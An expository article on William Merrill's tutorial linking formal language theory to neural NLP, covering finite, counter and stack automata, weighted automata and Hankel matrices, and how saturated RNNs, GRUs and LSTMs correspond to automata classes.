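# William Merrill's tutorial "Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP"

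## What is the tutorial, and why did Merrill think formal theory matters?

*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) is a 24-page tutorial by the computer scientist William Merrill. It introduces formal languages and automata to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to translate, classify and generate human language. A formal language is a set of strings, and an automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and changes its state by fixed rules. The tutorial then uses both ideas to describe what neural networks can compute. Merrill traces the connection between NLP and formal language theory back to Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957).

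Merrill posted the first version on arXiv on 19 February 2021, a second four days later, and the last on 27 July 2021, after readers sent him comments. He wrote for people with a background in NLP research and some knowledge of theory. He sketches proofs or states results without proof, and he warns that he leaves out large parts of the field's history. About half the text covers automata, and the rest covers neural networks. Many of the results on modern networks come from papers from 2018 to 2020, several of them Merrill's own, so the tutorial partly introduces a field and partly presents his own research programme.

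That programme began at Yale, where Merrill studied computer science and linguistics from 2015 to 2019. His thesis shares its title with his workshop paper *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), which supplies much of the tutorial's second half. His curriculum vitae (Merrill, 2023) lists a pre-doctoral post at the Allen Institute for AI from 2019 to 2021, when he wrote the tutorial, followed by a PhD at New York University. He is now an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, where he works mainly on the computational power and limits of transformers.

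### Strings, languages and grammars

An alphabet, written Σ, is any finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet. For example, ab, aabb and bbaba are strings over the alphabet {a, b}. Σ* is the set of all strings over Σ, and a formal language is any subset of Σ*. In NLP the symbols are usually words or pieces of words, called tokens, and the same definitions apply.

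Each string is finite, but most languages of interest contain infinitely many. A finite language poses no theoretical problem, because a table of its members settles every case. An infinite language needs a finite device that gets strings of any length right, and some kinds of device can do this where others cannot. There are also far more languages than devices. One can list all strings in order of length, so Σ* is countable, but by Cantor's theorem the collection of its subsets is not. A device with a finite description amounts to a string, so there are only countably many such devices, and almost every formal language has none that recognizes it. (A footnote in the February 2021 text gives the number of languages as ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. That is right only if one assumes the continuum hypothesis, though the argument needs no more than uncountability.)

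Merrill uses "grammar" more broadly than a linguist would, to mean any finite computational system that describes a language. He distinguishes three kinds by their output. A *recognizer* returns 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. For the language ab*, meaning one a followed by any number of b's, it returns 1 for abb and 0 for aba. A *transducer* turns a string over one alphabet into a string over another, for example by translating a sentence or mapping it to a logical formula. An *encoder* turns a string into a list of k rational numbers. One simple encoder counts the a's and b's, so aab becomes (2, 1).

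The encoder is the kind most similar to a neural network, which typically computes a vector from its input and leaves the decision to a final layer. A recognizer built on an encoder can't use information the encoder has discarded. For example, a final step added to the counting encoder can recognize strings with as many a's as b's by testing whether the two numbers are equal, but it can't distinguish ab from ba, because the encoder maps both to (1, 1).

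For every formalism, Merrill also asks the reader to separate the declarative question of how to write down the rules from the procedural question of how a machine runs them on a string. For ab*, the expression itself is the declarative part. The procedure starts in a state q₀, moves to q₁ on reading an a, stays in q₁ for each further b, rejects on any other symbol, and accepts if the string ends while the machine is in q₁. For a trained neural network, the procedure is completely known, since anyone with the weights can carry out the multiplications, but nobody has the rule in declarative form.

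### The networks in outline

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one token at a time and updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at each step. In the simplest version, the update is hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b). Here xₜ is the vector for the current token, training sets the weights W, U and b, and the function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is an RNN with a second vector, the cell state. The network updates the cell state by cₜ = fₜ⊙cₜ₋₁ + iₜ⊙c̃ₜ, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates fₜ and iₜ have entries between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old cell state to keep and how much of the new material c̃ₜ to add. No function bounds the sum, so the entries of the cell state can keep growing as the string gets longer.

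The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, uses a single gate to control both how much of the old state to keep and how much new content to add: hₜ = zₜ⊙hₜ₋₁ + (1−zₜ)⊙uₜ. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate uₜ that lies between −1 and 1, so the state always stays in that range. Much of the tutorial's account of recurrent networks depends on this small difference from the LSTM's equations.

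The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention instead of a state passed from token to token. At each position, the attention mechanism compares a query vector with a key vector for every available position, converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. This comparison does not depend on token order, so designers add positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's place. By the time Merrill wrote the tutorial, NLP had largely moved from LSTMs to transformers.

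### Expressivity and learnability

*Expressivity* concerns which languages or functions each of these architectures can compute with some setting of its weights, and *learnability* concerns which of them it learns to compute through training. A later survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), divides the literature the same way but uses the term "trainability" for the second topic.

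An experiment in the 2019 paper shows that a model can have enough memory for a task without learning a method that works on longer strings. Merrill trained an LSTM with attention to reverse random strings of 0s and 1s, about 10 symbols long. By his analysis, attention gives the model enough memory to do this. It scored 100% on held-out strings of the kind used in training, but only 51.7% on strings of about 50 symbols, roughly what random guessing would give.

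If no setting of a network's weights computes a language, no amount of training will produce a network that does. Impossibility results are therefore more useful than positive ones to anyone who cares about trained systems, provided they are about the networks people actually train. Merrill's theorems, however, are mostly about an idealization of those networks.

### The case for formal theory

Merrill's case for formal theory is spread across the tutorial and the 2019 paper, and it starts with history. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as units that fire when their summed input passes a threshold. *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, a survey of systems that combine networks with symbolic methods, credits them with showing that for every finite-state machine there is a network of such units with the same input-output behaviour, and vice versa. In 1956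 the logician Stephen Kleene characterized the input patterns that these "nerve nets" can detect, which are now called the regular languages and are the simplest class in the tutorial. Marvin Minsky developed the same model in a 1956 paper and in a 1967 textbook that Merrill refers readers to.

A single neuron is enough to show the match between neural networks and finite automata. Let its output hₜ be 1 if xₜ + hₜ₋₁ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, with h₀ = 0. Given a string of bits, the neuron outputs 0 until the first 1 arrives, and 1 from then on. This neuron with a loop is also a two-state automaton that recognizes the strings containing a 1. The history establishes that the two kinds of device coincide when neurons output only 0 or 1. Modern networks compute with graded values, so the correspondence needs a separate argument for them.

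Merrill thinks formal theory matters because neural networks are opaque. In the introduction to the 2019 paper, Merrill complains that it is hard to tell what kinds of computation a model can do and, when a model works, what it is doing. Merrill repeats the complaint about transformers in the tutorial, writing that "the highly distributed nature of transformer networks makes their inner workings mysterious", although researchers at first thought attention was interpretable. Automata are easier to reason about because their states and transitions are explicit and decades of theorems describe what each class can do. For instance, no finite automaton can check that a string has as many a's as b's, because the count can exceed any fixed number of states.

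The 2019 complaint raises two separate questions: what a network architecture can do, and what a network with a particular set of weights is doing. A theorem can answer the first, and Merrill's case for formal theory is much stronger on that question.

The argument is that if an architecture corresponds to a class of automata, whatever is true of the automata is true of the architecture, so one can predict its successes and failures without training anything. In the 2019 paper, Merrill proves such correspondences for networks whose weights have grown without limit, which turns smooth gates into on/off switches. Under that idealization, simple RNNs and GRUs are finite automata, while LSTMs can also count. LSTMs should therefore learn counting tasks that the other two cannot, as Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav had reported in 2018.

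Merrill's own test gave less clear results. He trained networks with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿc, with n between 5 and 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. To predict when the c will come, a network must count the a's. The simple RNN scored 100.0%, and the GRU and the LSTM 99.9% each. Merrill then added a little random noise to the networks' internal values. The LSTM stayed at 99.9%, while the simple RNN fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%. Both still predicted every c correctly, but they may have lost count and guessed c throughout the b's.

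So networks that are finite-state according to the theory did something no finite automaton can do. This doesn't refute any theorem, because the trained networks stored their counts in small differences between values, which the idealization removes. But predicting what networks will learn from the theorems requires a further assumption, that training under realistic conditions favours solutions that survive the idealization. Merrill said much the same in a blog post about the paper, *Theory of Saturated Neural Networks*, where he called theoretical capacity "(potentially) a good proxy" for what networks learn and suggested that the theory describes regularized networks, those trained under constraints such as added noise. In the tutorial, this assumption is still a conjecture, though more experiments support it.

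Merrill also hoped to learn something about language. Linguists have long placed human grammar among the classes of formal languages, so placing a network among them too makes it possible to compare the two. His example in the 2019 paper is the convolutional network, which scans a string through a window of fixed width. Merrill shows that it can recognize every "strictly local" language, one whose rules depend only on short stretches of neighbouring symbols. Jeffrey Heinz and other linguists have proposed such rules for the sound patterns of words, and Merrill suggests that this might explain why convolutional networks do well on text one character at a time, though he doesn't test the idea. He also notes that Heinz and colleagues thought the full range of sound patterns needs a richer class, which a single convolutional layer cannot handle.

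Merrill's most ambitious and least supported hope is that formal theory will help people interpret neural networks. The stated aim of the 2019 paper was to "increase our understanding and ability to interpret neural networks through the lens of theory". In the tutorial, Merrill writes more cautiously that formal analysis of transformers "could shed light on their capacity, inductive biases, or suggest principled methods of interpretability". An inductive bias is a network's tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The tutorial ends with open questions, including how to get from formal models to more interpretable systems.

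Merrill's own numbers are a reason to doubt that the step will be easy. His bound for an idealized simple RNN with k units is 2ᵏ states, which allows more than 10³⁰ states for a small network of 100 units. A theorem about finite automata applies however many states there are, so the size of the bound doesn't weaken predictions about what the architecture cannot do. But nobody can read an automaton that large, so to understand what the network was doing, someone would first have to find a much smaller one that behaves the same way. The counting experiment raises a different difficulty, because the simple RNN and the GRU counted by means outside the idealization. Merrill concedes that the way they encode the count is harder to interpret than the LSTM's.

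## How does the tutorial sort languages by the memory they need?

Merrill begins with machines whose only memory is a fixed number of states, then adds different kinds of memory and compares what each machine can recognize. Most of the comparisons rely on the fact that if a machine is in the same condition after reading two different beginnings of a string, it will accept or reject both when the same continuation follows. So if a continuation completes a valid string after one beginning but not the other, the machine must be in a different condition after each. The number of beginnings a machine must distinguish shows how much memory the language needs.

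### Regular languages and finite automata

A regular expression builds a language from single symbols using three operations. If e and d are regular expressions, e|d stands for every string in either language, and ed stands for every string from e followed by a string from d. The star, e*, stands for any number of strings from e joined together, including none. A language is regular if some regular expression, such as ab*, describes it.

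Merrill's definition has a small gap because it omits ∅, the empty language, which textbooks also count as an expression. Without ∅, no expression describes the empty language or any finite language that contains the empty string ε, such as {ε, a}. Only the star produces the empty string, and it always produces infinitely many other strings.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each symbol and current state. The machine for ab* has δ(a, q₀) = q₁, δ(b, q₁) = q₁ and F = {q₁}. Every other move leads to a third, "dead" state that the machine never leaves.

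Kleene's theorem states that a language has a regular expression if and only if some DFA recognizes it, provided the missing ∅ is added to the definition of regular expressions. Nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible moves at a step and accept if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state, recognize the same languages but can be much smaller. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states to recognize the strings of a's and b's whose tenth symbol from the end is an a, because at any a it can either keep reading or start counting the nine symbols that must follow. A DFA has to keep track of the last ten symbols, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

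### Learning an automaton from examples

A learner given a finite sample of strings, each labeled as inside or outside the language, can always build a DFA that fits the sample. One way is to build a tree with a state for each prefix of a sampled string, where the state at the end of each string accepts or rejects according to its label. But this tree doesn't generalize to new strings. Merrill invokes Occam's razor to suggest looking for the smallest DFA that fits, then reports Mark Gold's 1978 result that finding it is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always find it in time polynomial in the size of the sample.

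*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a proof by Zhang that shows why. The proof starts from graph colouring, the NP-hard problem of colouring the points of a graph with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points match. Every point and every link gets its own symbol. The sample marks the empty string as accepted and each single point as rejected. For a link e between points u and v, it marks ue as accepted and ve as rejected. Any DFA that fits the sample must be in different rejecting states after u and after v, so its rejecting states serve as colours. A graph can be coloured with K colours exactly when a DFA with K + 1 states fits the sample. A triangle needs three colours, so its smallest DFA has four states.

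Gold's proof was for Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions and can be more compact than DFAs. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found problems in published adaptations of it and gave a correct proof for DFAs over two symbols. So Merrill's statement is right, but the paper he cites doesn't quite prove it. The problem is also harder than he indicates. Dumitru and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, again unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a DFA much smaller than the tree. They prove that finding the smallest DFA remains hard even when the sample consists of every prefix of one string of 0s and 1s.

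Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) avoids the difficulty by letting the learner ask questions. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a string is in the language. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes an automaton and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, which is a string the automaton classifies incorrectly. L* uses these queries to find the smallest DFA in polynomial time.

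For example, when learning ab*, L* first finds that neither ε nor b is in the language and provisionally gives them the same state. The resulting automaton wrongly accepts ba. This counterexample shows that ε and b need different states, because appending a to ε gives a string in the language and appending a to b does not. L* adds a dead state for b, and the automaton is then correct. The hard part in practice is finding someone or something that can answer equivalence queries.

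### A finite automaton with a store

To go beyond regular languages, Merrill defines a data structure with a start value, a finite set of updates, and a readout that returns one of finitely many summaries of the current contents. An automaton controls the data structure, using each input symbol, its own state and the readout to select an update and a next state. It accepts or rejects based on the last state and the last readout. An ordinary DFA is the case where the data structure never changes.

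The readout has to be finite because an automaton that could read the whole value of a counter could have infinitely many accepting values. It could then accept aⁿ exactly when n belonged to some set that no computer program can decide.

A counter automaton's store is a list of k integers, all starting at 0. The updates add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, leave it alone or reset it to 0, and the readout shows only which counters are zero. A stack automaton's store is a string of 0s and 1s that starts empty. The updates add a symbol on top, remove the top symbol or do nothing, and the readout shows the top few symbols. Both machines make exactly one move per input symbol, which computer scientists call working in *real time*. This restriction matters because, with unlimited time, two counters are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can.

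Both machines can recognize the language aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, but no DFA can. A DFA with ten states must reach the same state on two of the eleven strings that consist of zero to ten a's, say aⁱ and aʲ. It then either accepts both aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ or rejects both, although only the first is in the language. The same argument works for any number of states.

A counter automaton can add 1 to its counter for each a and subtract 1 for each b. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) runs such a machine on aabb. The counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts. On aaba, an a arrives after a b, so the machine moves to a state from which it can't accept. Without this rule, it would accept abab, which also brings the counter back to 0. A stack automaton can store a symbol for each a and remove one for each b.

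### Where counting fails

The k-Dyck language consists of the correctly nested strings of k types of bracket. A machine needs only one counter to recognize 1-Dyck. It adds 1 for each opening bracket, subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, and rejects the string if a closing bracket arrives when the count is 0. It accepts if the count is 0 at the end of the string.

A machine with one counter for each of two bracket types can't check nesting, because the counters record how many brackets of each type are open but not the order in which they opened. On "([)]", the counts go (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), (0,0). Neither falls below zero and both end at zero, so the machine accepts the string even though it is badly nested. A stack keeps the order, because the bracket that must close next is always on top.

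Counting the cases shows that no method can match two types of brackets with a fixed number of states and counters that change by at most 1 per symbol. After 20 opening brackets of two types, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings, and each needs a different string of closing brackets to complete it. The machine must therefore be in a different condition after each. Two counters would each lie between −20 and 20, which allows at most 41² = 1,681 pairs of values, so the machine would need at least 624 states to tell all the strings apart. After 40 brackets it would need about 168 million. With more counters, the number of combinations of values still grows polynomially, while the number of strings doubles with each bracket. In 1968, Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg's *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* used the same kind of argument on strings that read the same backwards around a middle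 symbol.

Merrill found a related limit that affects meaning as well as grammar. In logical expressions that put the operator first, a single counter can check that every operator has its arguments by adding 1 for each "and" or "or" and subtracting 1 for each truth value. But it can't work out whether the expression is true. The expressions "or and 0 0 1" and "and or 0 0 1" take the counter through the same values, yet the first is true and the second is false. Finite states could handle this pair, but a row of p operators can specify at least 2ᵖ different functions of the values that follow, which is too many for the counters to distinguish as p grows.

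To explain why failing on Dyck languages is serious, Merrill uses a theorem that Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger published in 1963. The theorem is about context-free languages, which are generated by rules that replace a single category with a sequence of symbols and categories, like the rules of a phrase-structure grammar. According to the theorem, every context-free language L equals h(Dₖ ∩ R) for some Dyck language Dₖ, regular language R and mapping h. The intersection Dₖ ∩ R contains only the strings of Dₖ that also belong to R, and h replaces each bracket in those strings with a fixed string.

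Even-length palindromes of a's and b's are a simple example. They can be built from 2-Dyck by keeping only the strings in which all opening brackets come before all closing ones, then replacing each round bracket with a and each square bracket with b, so "([])" becomes abba. All the nesting comes from the bracket matching, so a machine that can't match several types of bracket lacks the mechanism that context-free languages have in common.

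Merrill's definition of the counter automaton doesn't quite match its source. He calls it equivalent to the real-time machines of 1968, but those could not reset a counter to 0 in one step, and Fischer and colleagues proved that this ability adds power. Their example is a language of repeated blocks, each made of 0s followed by 1s, with at least as many 0s as 1s. A machine with resets needs only one counter, which it clears at the start of each block. Without resets, leftover counts build up and the machine has no time to clear them, however many counters it has. The argument about 2-Dyck holds for either version, since a reset never makes a counter larger.

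### Where a stack fails

A machine with two counters can recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The first counter adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and the second adds 1 for each b and subtracts 1 for each c. On aabbcc, the first counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second goes 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. A stack automaton has to remove its record of the a's to compare them with the b's, so it has no record left to compare with the c's.

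Merrill refers to the pumping lemma to prove that no other use of the stack would work. Any long enough string in a context-free language contains two nearby pieces that can be repeated together without leaving the language. When n is large, two nearby pieces of aⁿbⁿcⁿ can't include all three letters, so repeating them makes the counts unequal. A counter machine needs at least two counters to recognize a language that isn't context-free. A single counter is in effect a stack with one kind of symbol, and Greibach (1975) showed in *A Note on the Recognition of One Counter Languages* that real-time stack machines can recognize every deterministic one-counter language.

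Merrill says that his stack automata recognize exactly the deterministic context-free languages. This is true of the usual deterministic pushdown automaton, but the machine he defines is weaker. It has two stack symbols and adds at most one per input symbol, so after n symbols the stack has at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 possible contents. In 3-Dyck there are 3ⁿ ways to open n brackets. For n = 20, that is about 3.5 billion bracket sequences but only 2.1 million possible stacks, and the ratio grows by about half with each further bracket. No fixed number of states can make up the difference, so the machine as defined can't recognize 3-Dyck, even though a stack is the natural device for it.

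Allowing any finite set of stack symbols fixes this problem but removes only part of the discrepancy. The full class also requires moves that read no input. For example, in one language each string starts with aᵐbⁿ and continues with either a c and m more a's or a d and n more b's. After a c, the machine has to clear n symbols off the stack to reach its record of the a's. A real-time machine can't do this because it must read an input symbol at every move.

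### What guessing adds

For finite automata, nondeterminism saves states but adds no languages. With a stack it does add some. In the language that contains aⁿbⁿ and aⁿb²ⁿ for every n, a deterministic stack automaton can't know at the first b whether to remove one symbol per b or one for every two. A nondeterministic one can try both. Nondeterministic stack automata recognize exactly the context-free languages. (Two counters handle this example without guessing: one gains 1 per a, the other gains 2, both lose 1 per b, and the machine accepts if either ends at 0. Merrill proved that adding 2 at once gives no extra power, because the machine can store half the count and keep the remainder in its state.)

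In a footnote, Merrill writes that he isn't sure what nondeterministic counter automata can recognize, and invites suggestions. Fischer and colleagues had partly answered this in their 1968 paper. They describe strings made up of blocks of 0s of various lengths, followed by a marker and a last block as long as one of the earlier ones. By the time it reaches the marker, a deterministic machine must have recorded which lengths have occurred. For lengths up to h there are 2ʰ − 1 possible sets, too many for any fixed number of counters. A nondeterministic machine needs only one counter, because it can pick one earlier block, count it and compare it with the last.

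A weaker nondeterministic machine has counters that can't go below zero and that it can test for zero only at the end. Sheila Greibach's work on multicounter machines, summarized in *Counter machines, Petri Nets, and Consensual Computation* (Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro, 2015), shows that its languages are exactly those that can be built from 1-Dyck by union, intersection and certain symbol-by-symbol substitutions. These include some languages that aren't context-free, but not every context-free language.

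Merrill's machines can test for zero at every step, so they recognize some languages that Greibach's weaker machines cannot, such as any number of aⁿbⁿ blocks in a row, with n free to change from block to block. But guessing doesn't help with 2-Dyck. If accepting runs for two different sequences of opening brackets pass through the same configuration, joining the start of one run to the end of the other gives an accepting run on a badly nested string. With no time limit, multicounter machines accept everything that Turing machines do, a result that Hromkovič (1986) repeats in *Hierarchy of Reversal Bounded One-Way Multicounter Machines*.

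### The Chomsky hierarchy and natural language

Chomsky's hierarchy, from the late 1950s, arranges languages in four nested classes. Type 3 contains the regular languages and Type 2 the context-free ones. Type 1, the context-sensitive languages, corresponds to nondeterministic Turing machines whose memory grows in proportion to the length of the input, and Type 0 to Turing machines without that limit. Counter languages don't fit between any two of these levels:

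| Language | Finite automaton | Counter automaton | Stack automaton | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab* | yes | yes | yes | Type 3 |
| aⁿbⁿ | no | yes | yes | Type 2 |
| 2-Dyck | no | no | yes | Type 2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | no | yes | no | Type 1 |

Context-free rules describe much of the nesting in human languages, but in 1985 Stuart Shieber argued from Swiss German that they are not enough. *The Formal Complexity of Natural Language Grammars Revisited*, a set of slides by Frank, one of Merrill's advisers, gives an example whose words, in order, are "we the children Hans the house let help paint". It means that we let the children help Hans paint the house. "The children" goes with "let", "Hans" with "help", and "the house" with "paint", so lines drawn between the pairs cross. A stack would return the nouns in the opposite order.

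The verbs also determine the case of their objects. "Help" takes the dative, and the other two take the accusative. If one groups the nouns and verbs by case, the grammatical sentences follow the pattern aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, which no context-free grammar generates. The argument assumes that the grammar allows such chains of any length, although people use only short ones.

Many linguists conclude that natural language is *mildly context-sensitive*, meaning slightly more complex than context-free. Merrill cites Shieber here, but Aravind Joshi introduced the term, also in 1985. As Frank explains, Joshi required limited crossing of this kind, sentence lengths that don't grow ever further apart, and parsing in polynomial time. These are criteria more than a formal definition, but several grammar formalisms meet them, including tree-adjoining grammar and combinatory categorial grammar.

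Marco Kuhlmann's counts, which Frank reproduces, suggest that a small step beyond context-free is about right. In collections of Danish and Czech sentences annotated for grammatical structure, 15% to 23% of the sentences had at least one phrase interrupted by other words, but more than 99.5% had no phrase split into more than two pieces.

Counter automata can handle aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, but they match this class poorly. They fail on nested brackets of two types, and they recognize the language of all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which Joshi wanted to exclude as too free to resemble human grammar.

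### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

The last machine in the first half of the tutorial is the weighted automaton, an encoder that returns a single number for each string. It has a weight for starting in each state, for each transition and for ending in each state. It scores a string by multiplying the weights along each path that reads the string, then adding up the results for all paths. Merrill allows other operations in place of multiplication and addition. If the weights are only 0 and 1, "and" replaces multiplication and "or" replaces addition, the result is a nondeterministic finite automaton.

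Merrill's example has two states and converts binary numerals to their values. Every path that counts starts in q₀ and ends in q₁. Staying in q₀ has weight 1, moving from q₀ to q₁ has the weight of the digit being read, and staying in q₁ has weight 2. On 101 there are three such paths:

- Moving at the first digit gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.
- Moving at the second digit gives 1 × 0 × 2 = 0.
- Moving at the third digit gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

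The total is 5. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the string, so a two-state weighted automaton can do far more than a two-state DFA. A similar automaton counts how often a symbol occurs. Unlike a counter automaton, though, a weighted automaton can't check whether its running total has reached zero and change its behaviour in response.

The Hankel matrix shows how many states such a function needs. It has a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, and each entry is the value of the function on the two joined together. For binary numerals, with the empty string counted as 0, one corner of the matrix is:

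| Beginning | ending ε | ending 0 | ending 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. Every row of the infinite matrix is a combination of the first two, because adding an ending v to a beginning u multiplies the value of u by 2 to the power of v's length and then adds the value of v. The matrix's rank, the smallest number of rows that can be combined to produce all the others, is therefore 2. This is also the smallest number of states that can compute the function.

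A finite rank always equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton. In an automaton with n states, a beginning affects the result only through n numbers, the total weights with which it reaches each state. Each entry in the matrix is a sum of those numbers multiplied by coefficients that depend only on the ending, so the rank can't exceed n. One can also construct an automaton with exactly r states from a matrix of finite rank r. For aⁿbⁿ, with 1 for members and 0 for other strings, the rows for a, aa, aaa and so on each have their 1 in a different column among b, bb, bbb and so on. The rank is therefore infinite, and no weighted automaton over the rational numbers computes this function.

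The tutorial contains two slips here. The formula for the matrix uses the row number for both the beginning and the ending, but the ending should use the column number. As printed, all columns would be identical and the rank could never exceed 1. The theorem also equates the rank with the number of states of "this WFA", meaning any weighted automaton that computes the function. It should specify the smallest such automaton, because one can add useless states to an automaton without changing what it computes.

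The matrix can also be used to learn weighted automata. The method fills in a finite block by evaluating the function on many strings, then calculates the weights using singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique. If the block has the same rank as the whole matrix and its entries are exact, the method recovers an equivalent automaton without the search that makes finding the smallest DFA so hard. Because it needs only the function's outputs, researchers have applied it to trained neural networks. However, Merrill cites a proof by Reda Marzouk and Colin de la Higuera that no algorithm can decide in general whether a weighted automaton and a recurrent network compute the same function.

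## How does it turn a neural network into an automaton?

In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks with rational weights are Turing-complete, meaning they can compute anything a computer program can. Merrill explains why this result doesn't apply to the networks people train. If it did, a simple RNN could recognize every language in the Chomsky hierarchy, and there would be little point in asking what an LSTM can do that a GRU can't. He then describes an idealization that he thinks is closer to practical networks.

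In the proof, the network stores a stack of 0s and 1s in a single number g. To put a 0 on top of the stack, the network replaces g with g/4 + 1/4, and to put a 1 on top, it replaces g with g/4 + 3/4. Starting from an empty stack with g = 0, adding a 0 and then a 1 gives 0.25 and then 0.8125. The top symbol is a 1 whenever g is at least 0.75, and the network can remove it by computing 4g − 3, which in this example restores 0.25. Two such stacks can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of its reading head, so the network can imitate the machine for as long as the machine runs.

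Practical networks lack the time and precision for this. They normally perform one step per token, while the proof lets the network keep running after the input has ended. (Siegelmann and Sontag's "linear time" means linear in the running time of the simulated machine.) Practical networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) estimate in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that a 32-bit number has room for about 15 zeros on such a stack.

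Merrill also doubts that training would find this solution. An error of 0.01 in g can change the fourth symbol from the top, so even a tiny change to the weights can ruin the encoding. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps, and Merrill thinks it is unlikely to settle on a solution that works only with exact weights. He offers this as an intuition, without proof.

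How much a network can compute depends heavily on the assumptions about its numbers. A network whose neurons output only 0 or 1 can compute no more than a finite automaton, but Merrill cites Jiří Šíma's result that three neurons with rational values are enough to make such a network Turing-complete. With real-valued weights, which can hold infinitely many digits, a network can even solve problems that no program can.

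### Saturation

Merrill's own assumption is that the weights are very large. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. The saturated network is

sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; ρθ) as ρ → ∞,

the output that the network approaches as one multiplies all its weights by an ever larger number ρ.

A single neuron outputs σ(wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the weight w by ρ changes the output to σ(ρwx). If wx = 0.2, the output is about 0.55 for ρ = 1, 0.88 for ρ = 10 and 1.00 for ρ = 100. If wx = −0.2, it is about 0.45, 0.12 and 0.00. As ρ goes to infinity, the output approaches 1 when wx is positive and 0 when wx is negative. With tanh in place of σ, the two limits are 1 and −1. If wx is exactly 0, σ gives 0.5 for every ρ, so the limit is also 0.5. Merrill mistakenly calls this limit undefined, and sets the case aside because almost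 no choice of weights produces it.

A saturated simple RNN has finitely many possible states, because each of its units is either −1 or 1. Conversely, Merrill shows how to build such a network from any finite automaton by giving it one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. The machine for ab* has three states and two symbols, so it needs six of these units, plus one that marks the first step. The unit for "in q₁, reading b" switches on if the current symbol is b and the previous step took the machine to q₁, meaning that the unit for "in q₀, reading a" or the unit for "in q₁, reading b" was on. A threshold can check this condition.

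*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves the same equivalence for simple RNNs using finite precision instead of saturation. But a fixed number of bits turns every recurrent network, including the LSTM, into a finite automaton, so finite precision can't distinguish the architectures. Saturation can, because it removes fine gradations between values without limiting how large the values become. Allowing unlimited values is close to practice, since a 32-bit floating-point number can count up in ones to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

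Convolutional networks are weaker than finite automata, with or without saturation. They can't recognize a*ba*, the strings with exactly one b. The network keeps only the largest response of each filter as its window moves along the string. If two b's are far apart, every window contains at most one of them, so the network's final vector is the same as for a string with a single b.

### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU can't

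In a saturated LSTM, the cell state is updated by cₜ = fₜ⊙cₜ₋₁ + iₜ⊙c̃ₜ, where each entry of the gates fₜ and iₜ is 0 or 1 and each entry of c̃ₜ is −1 or 1. If both gates are 1, the cell adds or subtracts 1. If fₜ is 1 and iₜ is 0, it keeps its value, and if both are 0, it resets to 0. These are the updates of a counter automaton. To count a's against b's, the network keeps both gates at 1 and sets c̃ₜ to 1 for each a and −1 for each b. On aabb, the cell state goes 1, 2, 1, 0.

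In the GRU's weighted average, hₜ = zₜ⊙hₜ₋₁ + (1−zₜ)⊙uₜ, a saturated gate keeps the old value where the entry of zₜ is 1 and replaces it with the new value, −1 or 1, where the entry is 0. The first a in aabb can move an entry of hₜ from 0 to 1, but the second a can't raise it to 2. Each entry of hₜ is always −1, 0 or 1, so k units have at most 3ᵏ configurations, however long the string.

After n symbols, an LSTM cell holds one of at most 2n + 1 whole numbers. It takes about log₂ n bits to store such a number, and a fixed number of cells only multiplies this by a constant. A network that controls a stack can store every symbol it reads, which takes n bits. The tutorial compares the architectures by this measure:

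| Saturated architecture | Memory after n symbols | Closest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | constant | weaker than a finite automaton |
| Simple RNN | constant | finite automaton |
| GRU | constant | finite automaton |
| LSTM | proportional to log n bits | counter automaton |
| RNN with a stack | proportional to n bits | stack automaton |

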